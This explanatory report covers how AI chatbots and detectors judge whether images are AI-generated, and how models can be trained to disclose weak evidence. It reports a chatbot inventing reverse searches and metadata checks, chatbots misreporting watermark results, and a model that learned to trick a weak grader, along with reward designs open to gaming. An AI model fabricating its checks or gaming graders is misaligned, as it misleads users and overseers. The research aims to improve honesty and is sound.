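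The models' explanations were less useful than their answers. They often cited skin that looked too smooth. Among AI portraits, answers that gave this reason were right 24 percentage points more often than average, but among real photographs they were right 78 points less often. The models gave this reason when they answered "AI", whether or not that was correct, so a reader learns mostly which answer the model chose. Almost half of the human participants said they had relied partly on intuition, but essentially none of the models' 3,738 explanations described the answer as a guess.

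News footage is harder to assess than portraits. For *AI Fools Itself*, a test by the ratings company NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 20 videos illustrating false claims. They removed Sora's visible logo with a free tool, then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video.

| Chatbot | Failed to identify the video as AI, logo removed | Failed, logo visible | Disclosed that it couldn't detect AI content |
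|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The failures in the first column include replies in which the chatbot declined to answer, so the chatbots vouched for fakes less often than they failed. They depended heavily on the logo, as the difference between the first two columns shows. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but ChatGPT mentioned this limitation in only one test in 40. In another test, it said that a fake video about digital identity cards "does not appear to be AI-generated".

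### Detectors trained on fakes

A trained detector is a program that has learned from labeled examples to score how likely a picture is to be fake. If most of the genuine pictures in a collection are in one file format and most of the fakes are in another, a detector can do well by learning to recognize only the format. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports results for eight detectors when the format no longer indicates which pictures are fake. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect separation of real from fake, their average scores ranged from 48.6% to 89.0%. The detector with the highest average scored 70.3% on its worst pairing of formats.

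Commercial tools show a similar spread. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports *NewsGuard*'s second test, which gave five detectors 15 genuine photographs from the war in Iran. ScamAI flagged six of them as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three, AI or Not one, and Hive and Sightengine none. The testers then used AI to change the photographs' meaning, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site. Sightengine caught only 5 of these 15, while AI or Not caught them all. With 15 pictures in each group, the exact rates are uncertain, but a tool can evidently avoid flagging genuine pictures by flagging so few pictures that it misses many fakes.

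The tools disagreed most about light edits. When the testers used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background, individual tools flagged between 27% and 93% of the pictures. ScamAI's co-founder said it counts any AI filter as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images. A user who sees the label "AI-generated" can't tell which standard the tool applies.

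A detector would be more informative if it showed where the edit was. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, trained a model to draw a box around the part of a picture that someone had changed. During training, the model earned a reward for each edited picture it recognized, equal to the overlap between its box and the true one:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside either box}}$$

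During training, the model earned a fixed reward for recognizing an untouched picture and nothing for a wrong verdict. On four test collections, it classified more pictures correctly than the specialized detectors the researchers compared it with. A reader who learns that the smoke in a photograph of a building is suspicious can check it against another photograph of the same building, whereas a score alone doesn't show which part to check.

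### Finding an earlier copy

Reverse image search is the usual way to catch a false caption. The search engine reduces a picture's colors, shapes and textures to a digital fingerprint and looks for pages with a matching image. If a photograph that supposedly shows last night's flood appeared in a newspaper two years ago, the caption is wrong.

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten press photographs and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. Of 280 answers, 14 had the place, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5, the newest model, got all three right in just over a quarter of its answers, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search.

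The other models usually generated a description of the picture and searched for that. One chatbot traced a photograph of floods in Valencia this way, using details such as a Spanish license plate. But many pictures fit the same description. One model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one wrecked by shelling in Ukraine, because both pictures showed a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok placed the Valencia flood in Venice because someone in the photograph was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt.

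Every model called at least one of the ten genuine photographs AI-generated. GPT-5 dismissed a Reuters photograph from Gaza, saying that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets. Even if the search had been thorough, that would be weak evidence, because search engines don't index everything. Copilot invented its checks. For a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it claimed to have read the camera's data, run three reverse image searches and consulted copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. Such a disclosure is worse than none, because it gives readers made-up reasons to believe a wrong answer.

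A successful search can also mislead a model that accepts the results as true. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes AI search summaries that repeated false captions on real footage. When a miscaptioned video goes viral, most of the matching pages may carry the same wrong caption, and they count as one source. The earliest copy found is usually better evidence than the other matches, though it may not be the original.

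### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a signal that a company puts into the AI content it generates so that software can recognize the content later. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, SynthID, in which an encoder program adds the watermark to a finished picture and a decoder program looks for it. Because the signal is in the picture, it can survive a screenshot. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes used SynthID to expose a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, which The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes as the system's first major success.

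A watermark decoder can identify AI-generated images that a model misses when it judges by appearance. According to RNZ (2025), the news agency AFP found in November 2025 that Gemini had called a picture of a protest genuine, although Google's own AI had generated it. Google added a check for its SynthID watermark in images to the Gemini app that month and later extended it to video and audio. For a video, Gemini can report which segments contain the watermark.

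Google's decoder is of little use for content from companies that don't use SynthID. OpenAI now adds SynthID to its images, but according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini can recognize only content from Google's own tools. Watermarks can also fail after simple cropping. In a Reuters analysis reported in *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos* (Sarwar, 2026), Meta's detector missed more than half of the cropped pictures from Meta's own generator.

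Even when the decoder works, a chatbot can misreport its result. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini about a doctored photograph the White House had posted. Gemini first reported that the photograph carried Google's watermark and later that Google's AI had not made it. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) found that Gemini contradicted itself about a single video, apparently because it mixed up results within a conversation. A system could avoid some of these errors by showing the decoder's own output beside the chatbot's explanation.

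In October 2026 Google opened its standalone SynthID Detector to everyone. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The label is also a problem because it covers both an invented scene and a real photograph brightened with AI.

### Signed records of origin and editing

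Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. They follow the C2PA standard, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, news organizations and AI companies all use the standard, so a record can support a photograph's authenticity or identify an image as AI-generated.

To make a record, a camera or program first computes a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the picture's data. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash. The camera or program then writes the hash into the record, along with details such as the tool and the date, and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A certificate links the signer's name to a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to make one.

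The checking program recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record. If someone has changed the picture, the two won't match. If someone has changed the record, the signature check will fail. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so an honest edit is recorded and doesn't cause an error.

None of this helps if the record is gone. The record is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots, among other things, can remove or break it. Without it, the checking program has nothing to compare and reports no error. A forger can remove the record from a generated picture by taking a screenshot, and someone forwarding a holiday photograph may remove its record by accident.

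A missing record is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose that 95% of the fakes on a website and 98% of the genuine pictures have no record. If a picture had a 50% chance of being fake, finding no record lowers that chance to 49%. A missing record would be stronger evidence if the picture came from an agency that signs everything it sends out.

Even a valid provenance record shows only that a particular signer vouched for it and that the file hasn't changed since. A photograph's signature stays valid when someone posts the photo with the wrong date, and a signing camera will sign a photo of a fake displayed on a screen. OpenAI tells users that a provenance signal doesn't guarantee that content is accurate or in the right context.

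OpenAI offers a public tool that checks images for Content Credentials and SynthID, and audio for SynthID. If it finds nothing, it draws no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the file. Google is less careful, telling users on its help page that a missing SynthID watermark means Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture. Yet on the same page, Google acknowledges that repeated alterations can make the watermark undetectable and that small edits may never have been watermarked. OpenAI gives developers the Content Credentials and SynthID results separately, with no overall verdict, which makes it easier for an AI system to report what each check found.

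### How often is a flagged picture fake?

The answer depends on how many of the pictures are fake to begin with, a figure called the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 are fake. The detector catches 90 of them, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged pictures are fake, or about 15%. If half the pictures are fake, it catches 4,500 and wrongly flags 250, and about 95% of the flagged pictures are fake. With $p$ for the base rate:

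$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.90\,p}{0.90\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

The same calculation works for the portrait results of Kim and colleagues.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures flagged | Flagged pictures that are fake, if 1% are fake | If 25% are fake | If 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 15% | 86% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 4% | 59% | 81% |
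| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | 37% | 95% | 98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% is one photograph out of 66, so the figures in its row are imprecise. But when fakes are rare, the rate of wrong flags matters far more than the last few percentage points of the detection rate. Claude Fable 5 caught every fake, but if 1% of portraits were fake, 24 of every 25 it flagged would be genuine.

A model can't read the base rate of manipulation from a picture, so it has to estimate it from the circumstances, such as whether the picture came from a user's own camera or from an anonymous account during a war. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity's fact-checkers examine. But the charity chooses claims that already look doubtful, and not all of those claims involve pictures, so the share among ordinary photographs is probably much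 lower.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the example, a second flag from an equally good and fully independent detector would raise the chance of a fake from 15% to 77%. In practice, the mistakes probably overlap. Executives at three of the companies in Blachez and colleagues' test blamed wrong flags on low resolution, compression or poor image quality, so if one tool wrongly flags a compressed photograph, the others may too.

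### Wrong flags and genuine evidence

During the war in Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumors of his death. Users ran it through the AI detector Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some cited the score as proof that he was dead. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real. Blachez and colleagues think a filter that slightly blurred the background caused the high score.

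Politicians and others can benefit from such mistakes by dismissing real evidence against them as fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", and Tech Policy Press notes that the accusation takes almost no effort to make. A detector's score makes the accusation look like a technical finding, and a chatbot that repeats the score can spread the accusation further. The person who took the photograph may then have to prove that it is genuine, which can be impossible without the original file.

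Missing a fake can also do serious harm, so a system shouldn't withhold a detector's flag. It can report the flag along with the detector's error rate and what other checks found. For example, it might write, "One detector flagged this photograph, but it also flags about 5% of genuine ones. A news agency published the same photograph in 2024 and named the photographer, so it is probably real, but it can't show last night's fire." The user then knows the likely problem is the date. When the checks find nothing, the system might write, "I found no watermark or signed record, but many genuine pictures and many fakes have neither." It should call a picture "fake" only if it explains what is false about it, since an AI edit can mean brightening a photograph or adding a missile to it.

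## How can models be trained to report evidence quality?

Developers train language models partly by rewarding some answers more than others. If the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer discloses weak evidence, training won't encourage a model to disclose it. The leading methods reward related behaviors, such as quoting a source exactly or stating confidence honestly, and each provides part of what is needed to reward disclosure.

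### Rewarding answers that come with quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company DeepMind trained GopherCite, a large model that backed each answer with a quotation from a web page. The system sent each question to Google, gave the model the resulting pages, and forced every quotation to match its page exactly. Paid raters chose between pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a sensible reply, and "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

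The researchers used about 33,000 rated pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

The best versions generated up to 64 candidate answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters judged the chosen answer both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. The system could also reply "I don't know" when the best score fell below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%. The two test sets had only 115 and 121 questions.

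This reward trained the model to find a convincing passage, but it didn't account for the quality of the source. The system passed pages to the model regardless of source. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it couldn't penalize a quotation that stopped just before an important qualification. A perfect quotation from a hoax site could score as high as one from a medical journal, unless a rater happened to know that the claim was false. GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues point out that a document can support a false claim, for example because it describes a fictional world.

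Users also learned little about the evidence when the model declined to answer. They couldn't tell from "I don't know" whether the search had found nothing, only poor pages, or good pages that disagreed.

### Recording how each sentence uses its source

A citation is more useful if it shows which sentence of the source the answer relies on, and whether the answer repeats that sentence or goes beyond it. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label every sentence it writes with a provenance triple, which gives the source document, the sentence within it, and one of three relations. The relation is "quotation" if the answer repeats the source, "compression" if it summarizes the source, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from the source.

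The researchers started from a public collection of long answers with their source documents. GPT-4o proposed the triples, and three annotators screened them. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and that the relation was correct. The resulting dataset, ReFInE, has 12,540 examples for the first stage of training, 5,256 for the second and 4,838 for testing.

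The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the example answers, including the triples. The second was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their average is 0.4. Training makes the 0.6 answer more likely and the 0.2 answer less likely, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. Because each answer is compared only with others to the same question, training doesn't favor every answer to a question just because the question is easy.

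The reward in the second stage scores content and provenance. For content, a program pairs each sentence the model wrote with the most similar sentence in the reference answer and measures how much wording they share. A sentence that resembles nothing in the reference earns zero. For provenance, the program compares the triples attached to matching sentences and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's triples that are right with the share of correct triples it found. For example, if the reference cites one sentence as a quotation and another as an inference, and the model cites both as quotations, only one triple is right and the score is 0.5.

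The table shows provenance F1 out of 100 and an overall score from 1 to 5 that a language model gave for correctness, fluency and traceability.

| Model | Provenance F1 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 2.57 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, first stage only | 50.5 | 2.62 |
| Both stages, full reward (GenProve) | 51.2 | 3.14 |
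| Both stages, provenance reward only | 60.3 | 2.71 |
| Both stages, content reward only | 24.7 | 2.20 |

Nearly all the gain in provenance came from imitation training. GRPO added less than a point to the provenance score, though it raised the overall score considerably. GenProve also had an advantage in the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini, because it was trained on thousands of examples that followed the same conventions, while those models only had the labels explained in a prompt.

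In the last row, where the second stage rewarded content alone, provenance F1 fell from 50.5 to 24.7, so the model lost much of what it had learned from the examples. Its wording also drifted far from the reference answers, so that run may have gone wrong in other ways. Still, a model that learns to mention weak evidence in one stage of training could plausibly stop doing so in the next if the later reward doesn't cover it.

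GenProve scored 65.3 on quotations, 25.8 on compressions and 29.4 on inferences. The labels are therefore least reliable for compressions and inferences, where readers need them most, since a reader can check a quotation by searching the page for it. For the photograph with glare, accurate labels would disclose that the model read the drug's name from the photograph but inferred the strength.

Like GopherCite's reward, this one has no term for the quality of the source, so a correct triple gets the same reward whether it points to a government report or a stranger's blog. A developer could add fields for the page's date, its publisher and whether it is secondhand, and score them the same way, if the training data had correct labels for them.

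### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess can only gain under this rule, and the model earns nothing extra for admitting that it guessed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model also states a confidence $q$ and pays a penalty for being far from the truth. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

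$$a - (q - a)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.4 if it claims to be certain and 0.09 if it states 30%. The best possible average is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer.

Small changes to the formula can make it reward deliberately wrong answers. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding the reward for correctness fixes this for the squared penalty, because the wrong answer then scores 0, while an honest answer with 30% confidence averages 0.09. It doesn't fix it for the logarithmic penalty, another common choice, because the honest answer then averages about −0.31 and the deliberately wrong one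 still scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions that each needed facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. On similar questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its gap only to 0.34. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR, which is still large.

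To earn this reward, the model has to adjust its confidence when the paragraph is missing, but it doesn't have to mention the gap. It writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence number, and the reward depends only on the number. The researchers knew which paragraphs they had removed, so they could also have scored whether the analysis identified the gap, which would have rewarded evidence disclosure as well as calibration.

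In *RL-ARC*, a successor to RLCR, Lee and Lee (2026) train models to report their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answer. They reduce the reward for a right answer when the two confidence scores differ, and for a wrong answer when confidence in the reasoning is high. On unfamiliar tasks, calibration error was lower than with RLCR, at 0.16 instead of 0.20 for one model and 0.17 instead of 0.22 for another.

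The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound, even though the second number looks like a report on the basis for the answer. The reward also favors understatement. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is right half the time scores best by stating 40% for its answer and 20% for its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering all the numbers, which helps when a model is overconfident.

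Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to disclosure in *NOVA* by training models to judge retrieved passages before answering. They first gave small models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, the models' confidence stayed about the same, but their calibration became much worse. When the added passages were irrelevant, the models' confidence went up.

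The researchers then built training examples with known mixtures of supporting, contradictory and irrelevant passages. The model had to label each passage and the whole group, then give an answer and its confidence in that answer. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 filtered examples improved calibration by 10.9% on questions like those in training and by 8.0% on others. A system could show readers such labels almost unchanged, for example as "two of these three pages contradict each other".

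One rule behind the training is harder to defend. Under this rule, the model should fall back on what it learned in training when passages conflict, because it can't reliably determine which passage is right. This makes sense if nothing distinguishes the passages. But if one is a current official notice and the other an old forum post, the model would be ignoring good evidence in favor of training data that may be older than both. It would also need to tell the reader that the answer came from neither passage.

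### A separate report on the answer

A single reward for accuracy, helpfulness and style may discourage a caveat that makes an answer less pleasing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered and was then instructed to write a "confession", a report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it had followed them, and any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty. That score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to a shortcut without lowering the answer's reward.

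In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this figure over all cases, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model this way only on a small scale.

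For evidence disclosure, the uncertainties are the most useful part of the report. A model might give the strength of the tablets in its answer and admit in the confession that it inferred the number. The separate reward helps when the model noticed the glare but left it out to make the answer smoother. It doesn't help when the model missed the glare, and OpenAI found that most failed confessions came from genuine confusion of this kind. The developer would also have to show the confession to the user, preferably beside the claim it concerns, since the Iraq intelligence shows how easily separate caveats get lost.

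### Naming the source of facts learned in training

A model that answers from its training has no retrieved page to describe. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to provide a source by giving each training document an identifier and teaching a model to state the identifier along with the fact. They used a small model and 100,000 documents about invented people. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time.

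The position of the identifier mattered a lot. Placing it once at the end of a document taught the model to link it to the whole text but not to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but increased the training text by about 80%. Placing it once also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this made each answer longer.

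Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and a large archive of web pages, with document titles as identifiers. They added generated exercises, some asking for facts from a named document and others asking which document contained a fact. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with only placing the title at the end of each document. Citations were still improving when the exercises amounted to 16 times the original text.

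A title would let a system look up the document's date and publisher, or check whether a journal had retracted it. But the same fact may appear on thousands of web pages, and a model could name a suitable one without having learned the fact there. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by attaching identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. A model trained that way might cite Wikipedia for something it learned mainly from forum posts, which would make the evidence look better than it was.

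### Ranking sources without retraining the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can instruct it to weigh its sources, which helps some models, or change which pages it receives. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type. Peer-reviewed papers got 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.50 would therefore score 0.475 and rank above an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.80, which would score 0.24.

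On ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two questions. These results are tentative because there were so few questions.

The researchers chose the scores by judgment. The method also works only if the labels are true, and a forger could label a false page "peer-reviewed". Even leaving the label off AI text would help the forger, because documents of unknown type got a score of 0.35, higher than honestly labeled AI text.

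Reranking improves the evidence but gives the reader no information about it. If every available page is poor, the least poor one still comes first. However, the system could print the label it used for ranking, such as "blog" or "government report", beside the citation.

### Making good evidence worse on purpose

To reward a model for disclosing flaws in its evidence, developers need examples whose flaws they already know. The easiest way to get them is to damage good evidence. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with 11,000 pictures in *Robust-R1*. A program added defects such as motion blur, lens flare, compression or darkness, each at a random strength between 0 and 1, and recorded what it had added.

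Training then rewarded a small vision-language model for identifying the defects. The model earned 1 minus the error in its strength estimate when it named the correct type, and lost 1 when it named the wrong type. For example, if the program had added blur at 0.6 and the model reported blur at 0.5, the model earned 0.9. This reward made the model better at identifying defects and estimating their strength. The full training raised its overall score on a test with damaged pictures from 0.485 to 0.502, while the same training without this reward raised it to 0.488.

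A reward for disclosure would need to avoid two flaws in the printed formula. The formula compares every defect the model names with every defect in the picture and deducts 1 for each pair that doesn't match. If a picture has both blur and flare, a perfect report gains 2 for the matches and loses 2 for the mismatched pairs, so it scores no better than reporting no defects. If a picture has no defects, there are no pairs to compare, so a false alarm isn't penalized. The researchers' program may handle these cases differently.

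A bigger problem is that Tang and colleagues aim to train the model to give the same answer for a damaged picture as it would for the clean one. To produce example reasoning, they gave GPT-4o the damaged picture and the correct answer, and asked it to reason as if the picture were intact. This may teach a model to look harder when the detail is still faintly visible, but when the detail is gone, the model learns to describe things it can't see. For the photograph with glare, the ideal reply under this training would again be "20 mg", with no warning to the user.

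Other systems already describe damage and could pass those descriptions on to users. The model in *Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (2026) learned to write a phrase such as "severe blur degradation" and then estimate the measurements behind it. In an example from *CLEAR* (2026), a model reports that motion blur has made a sign unreadable, requests a restored image and then reads "NO PARKING". Because the system reconstructed that image, the final answer should mention that the words came from a reconstruction. These descriptions can also be wrong. In *SpaceDG* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognized most kinds of damage but did much worse on haze and low resolution, and these errors led to mistakes in its answers.

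To train disclosure, a developer would pair each damaged item with the statement a reader ought to see. The same approach works for text.

| Original evidence | Change | What the answer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of a tablet label | Glare over the strength | The strength is unreadable |
| The same photograph | Equal glare over a blank corner | Nothing |
| This month's page of opening hours | A version from three years ago | The page's age |
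| A government report | A news summary that omits a qualification | The claim is secondhand |
| Five separate eyewitness accounts | Five rewrites of one account | All five rest on one observation |

The examples in the second row are as important as the others because without them a model can earn its reward by reporting every bright patch. The developer could decide which pictures are inadequate for a question by showing them to people who haven't seen the originals and checking whether they can answer it.

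Artificial damage may also leave traces that real damage doesn't. Some detectors of fake images learned to recognize a file format instead of a forgery. A model could likewise learn to recognize the glare that one program adds and miss the reflection of a real lamp. Some of the training photographs should therefore come from ordinary users, with people labeling the defects.

### Scoring the disclosure

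Once the developer has labels for whether the evidence is adequate, they can also use the squared penalty from RLCR to score the model's disclosure. The model states the probability that its evidence is inadequate for the question. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the label, which is 1 for inadequate evidence and 0 for adequate evidence.

| Stated probability that the evidence is inadequate | Cost on an inadequate input | Cost on an adequate input | Average cost |
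|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 90% on inadequate inputs, 5% on adequate ones | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.004 |

The last figure is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.004. A model that always warns scores four times worse than one that never warns. Stating 20% every time is better than either and perfectly calibrated, but the owner of a spoiled photograph learns nothing about that photograph from it. A model can get well below 0.16 only by distinguishing good inputs from bad ones.

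A model benefits even if it detects only some inadequate inputs. Suppose 20 of every 100 inputs are inadequate, and the model recognizes 10 of them with certainty but can't tell the other 10 from adequate ones. It should report a 100% chance of inadequacy for the 10 it recognizes and about 11% for the remaining 90. Its average penalty is then about 0.089, and each improvement in detecting defects lowers it further.

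If the developer damages half of the training pictures but only 20% of users' pictures are inadequate, the model will learn to report a 50% chance of inadequacy for pictures it can't classify, and will warn users too often. The developer can prevent this by matching the proportions or correcting the probabilities afterwards.

A developer could score separate probabilities for glare, age, secondhand reporting and copying, and have the system name the likely problems so that the user also learns what is wrong with the evidence.

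### What graders reward by mistake

A person or another model often scores the answers, and either may reward the wrong things. Menick and colleagues found that raters often preferred answers for their structure rather than their content. OpenAI reports that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

Even a slight preference for confidence distorts the reward. Suppose a grader adds a bonus of $b$ times the stated confidence to the RLCR reward. The best confidence to state is then no longer $p$ but

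$$q = p + \frac{b}{2}$$

up to a limit of 100%. With a bonus of 0.2, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by stating 70%. A grader who likes caution causes the opposite problem. If the same bonus applies to warnings, a model that sees a 5% chance of inadequate evidence does best by stating 15%.

Boilerplate such as "the image may be unclear" is especially hard to penalize if the grader reads only the reply. The grader needs the photograph or, better, the record of how the developer altered it. It can then compare replies to the clean and damaged versions of the same item. If a true warning adds 1 point and a false one subtracts 1, a model that gives the same warning for both versions scores zero in total.

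A grader can also agree with people on average and still miss such errors. Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their model grader's scores and human ratings across the systems they tested. The grader therefore ranks whole systems much as people do, but it might still miss one false caveat in an otherwise good answer.

Confessions may be less vulnerable to a weak grader. When OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to train a model, the model learned to trick it, and the true accuracy of its main answers fell. Its confessions became more accurate even though the same grader scored them, apparently because admitting the trick was easier than inventing a convincing cover story. Evidence disclosures may not have this advantage. Unlike a model that has cheated, a model that hasn't noticed glare in an image has no specific fact to admit, but it can still write "the image may be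 unclear", and a weak grader may reward that.

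## How can a model's report about its evidence be checked?

A disclosure such as "according to a 2024 trial" comes from the same model as the answer, so it can also be wrong. Checking it involves four questions, each of which takes more work to answer than the one before. A simple program can test a link to see whether the source exists, but judging whether the source supports the claim means reading the page. Measuring whether it influenced the answer usually means running the model again, and testing whether it is as good or as bad as the model reports means preparing evidence with known flaws.

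### Does the source exist?

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes the Tow Center's test of eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool passages from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

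In Grok 3's 200 replies, 154 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies. Some tools gave working links but credited the reporting to Yahoo News or AOL, which had only republished it.

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases by looking up failed links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counting an address as invented if the archive has no copy. Across ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed.

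Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, had the highest rates, with 18.5% of its links failing, including 13.3% that were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent had rates of 10.1% and 3.5%, so about two-thirds of its failed links had once worked. The distinction is useful to developers because a more up-to-date search index would fix links that once worked but not invented ones.

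Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that runs this check while they write. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of links, often because the site blocked automated visits or charged for access. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

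The checking program can make mistakes too. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open models unsolved biomedical questions and looked up the 4,863 citations they produced. The first pass overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold because it counted temporary database errors as missing records. The corrected figure was about 35, or 0.7%.

### Does the source support the claim?

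A citation supports an answer if the cited source contains what the answer attributes to it. One model in Jeong's test reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a real paper. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the cited paper was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

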